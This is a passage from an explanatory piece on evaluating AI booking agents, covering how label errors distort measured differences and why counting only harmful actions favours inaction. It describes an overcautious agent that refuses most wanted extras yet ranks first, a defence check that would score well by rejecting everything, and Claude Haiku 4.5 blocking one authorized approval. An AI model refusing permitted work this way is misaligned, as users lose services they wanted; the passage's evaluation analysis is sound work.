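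Random mistakes in the labels make a good agent look worse. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong in each half, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). With 15% of the labels wrong, a true difference of 80 points would measure as 56.

Labelling mistakes are more dangerous when they all favour the same answer. If labellers assume that nobody wants paid extras, an agent that refuses every extra will look excellent. It is safer to base the labels on answers from real travellers, collected in the way proposed for training. The tester can then pair a traveller who wants the insurance with one who doesn't, keeping the two bookings otherwise as similar as possible.

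#### Only harmful actions count

Ranking agents only by how often they do something the user didn't want favors inaction, since an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score. Of the three agents in the table, the overcautious one ranks first on this measure, with 5 unwanted actions compared with 10 for the agent that attends to purpose, even though it failed to do 80 of the 100 things that users would have welcomed.

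The same problem applies to defences. Hossen points out that without authorized and near-miss tasks, a check that rejects every request would score as well as one that distinguishes authorized requests from unauthorized ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the explicit instruction, one of 10 authorized approvals didn't go through, possibly because of the instruction.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent tends to make. The agent that relies on wording makes the right choice in 105 of its 200 cases and the overcautious one in 115, yet the first would buy insurance for almost everybody and the second for almost nobody. Developers need separate counts of unwanted actions and needless refusals, because fixing one often makes the other worse.
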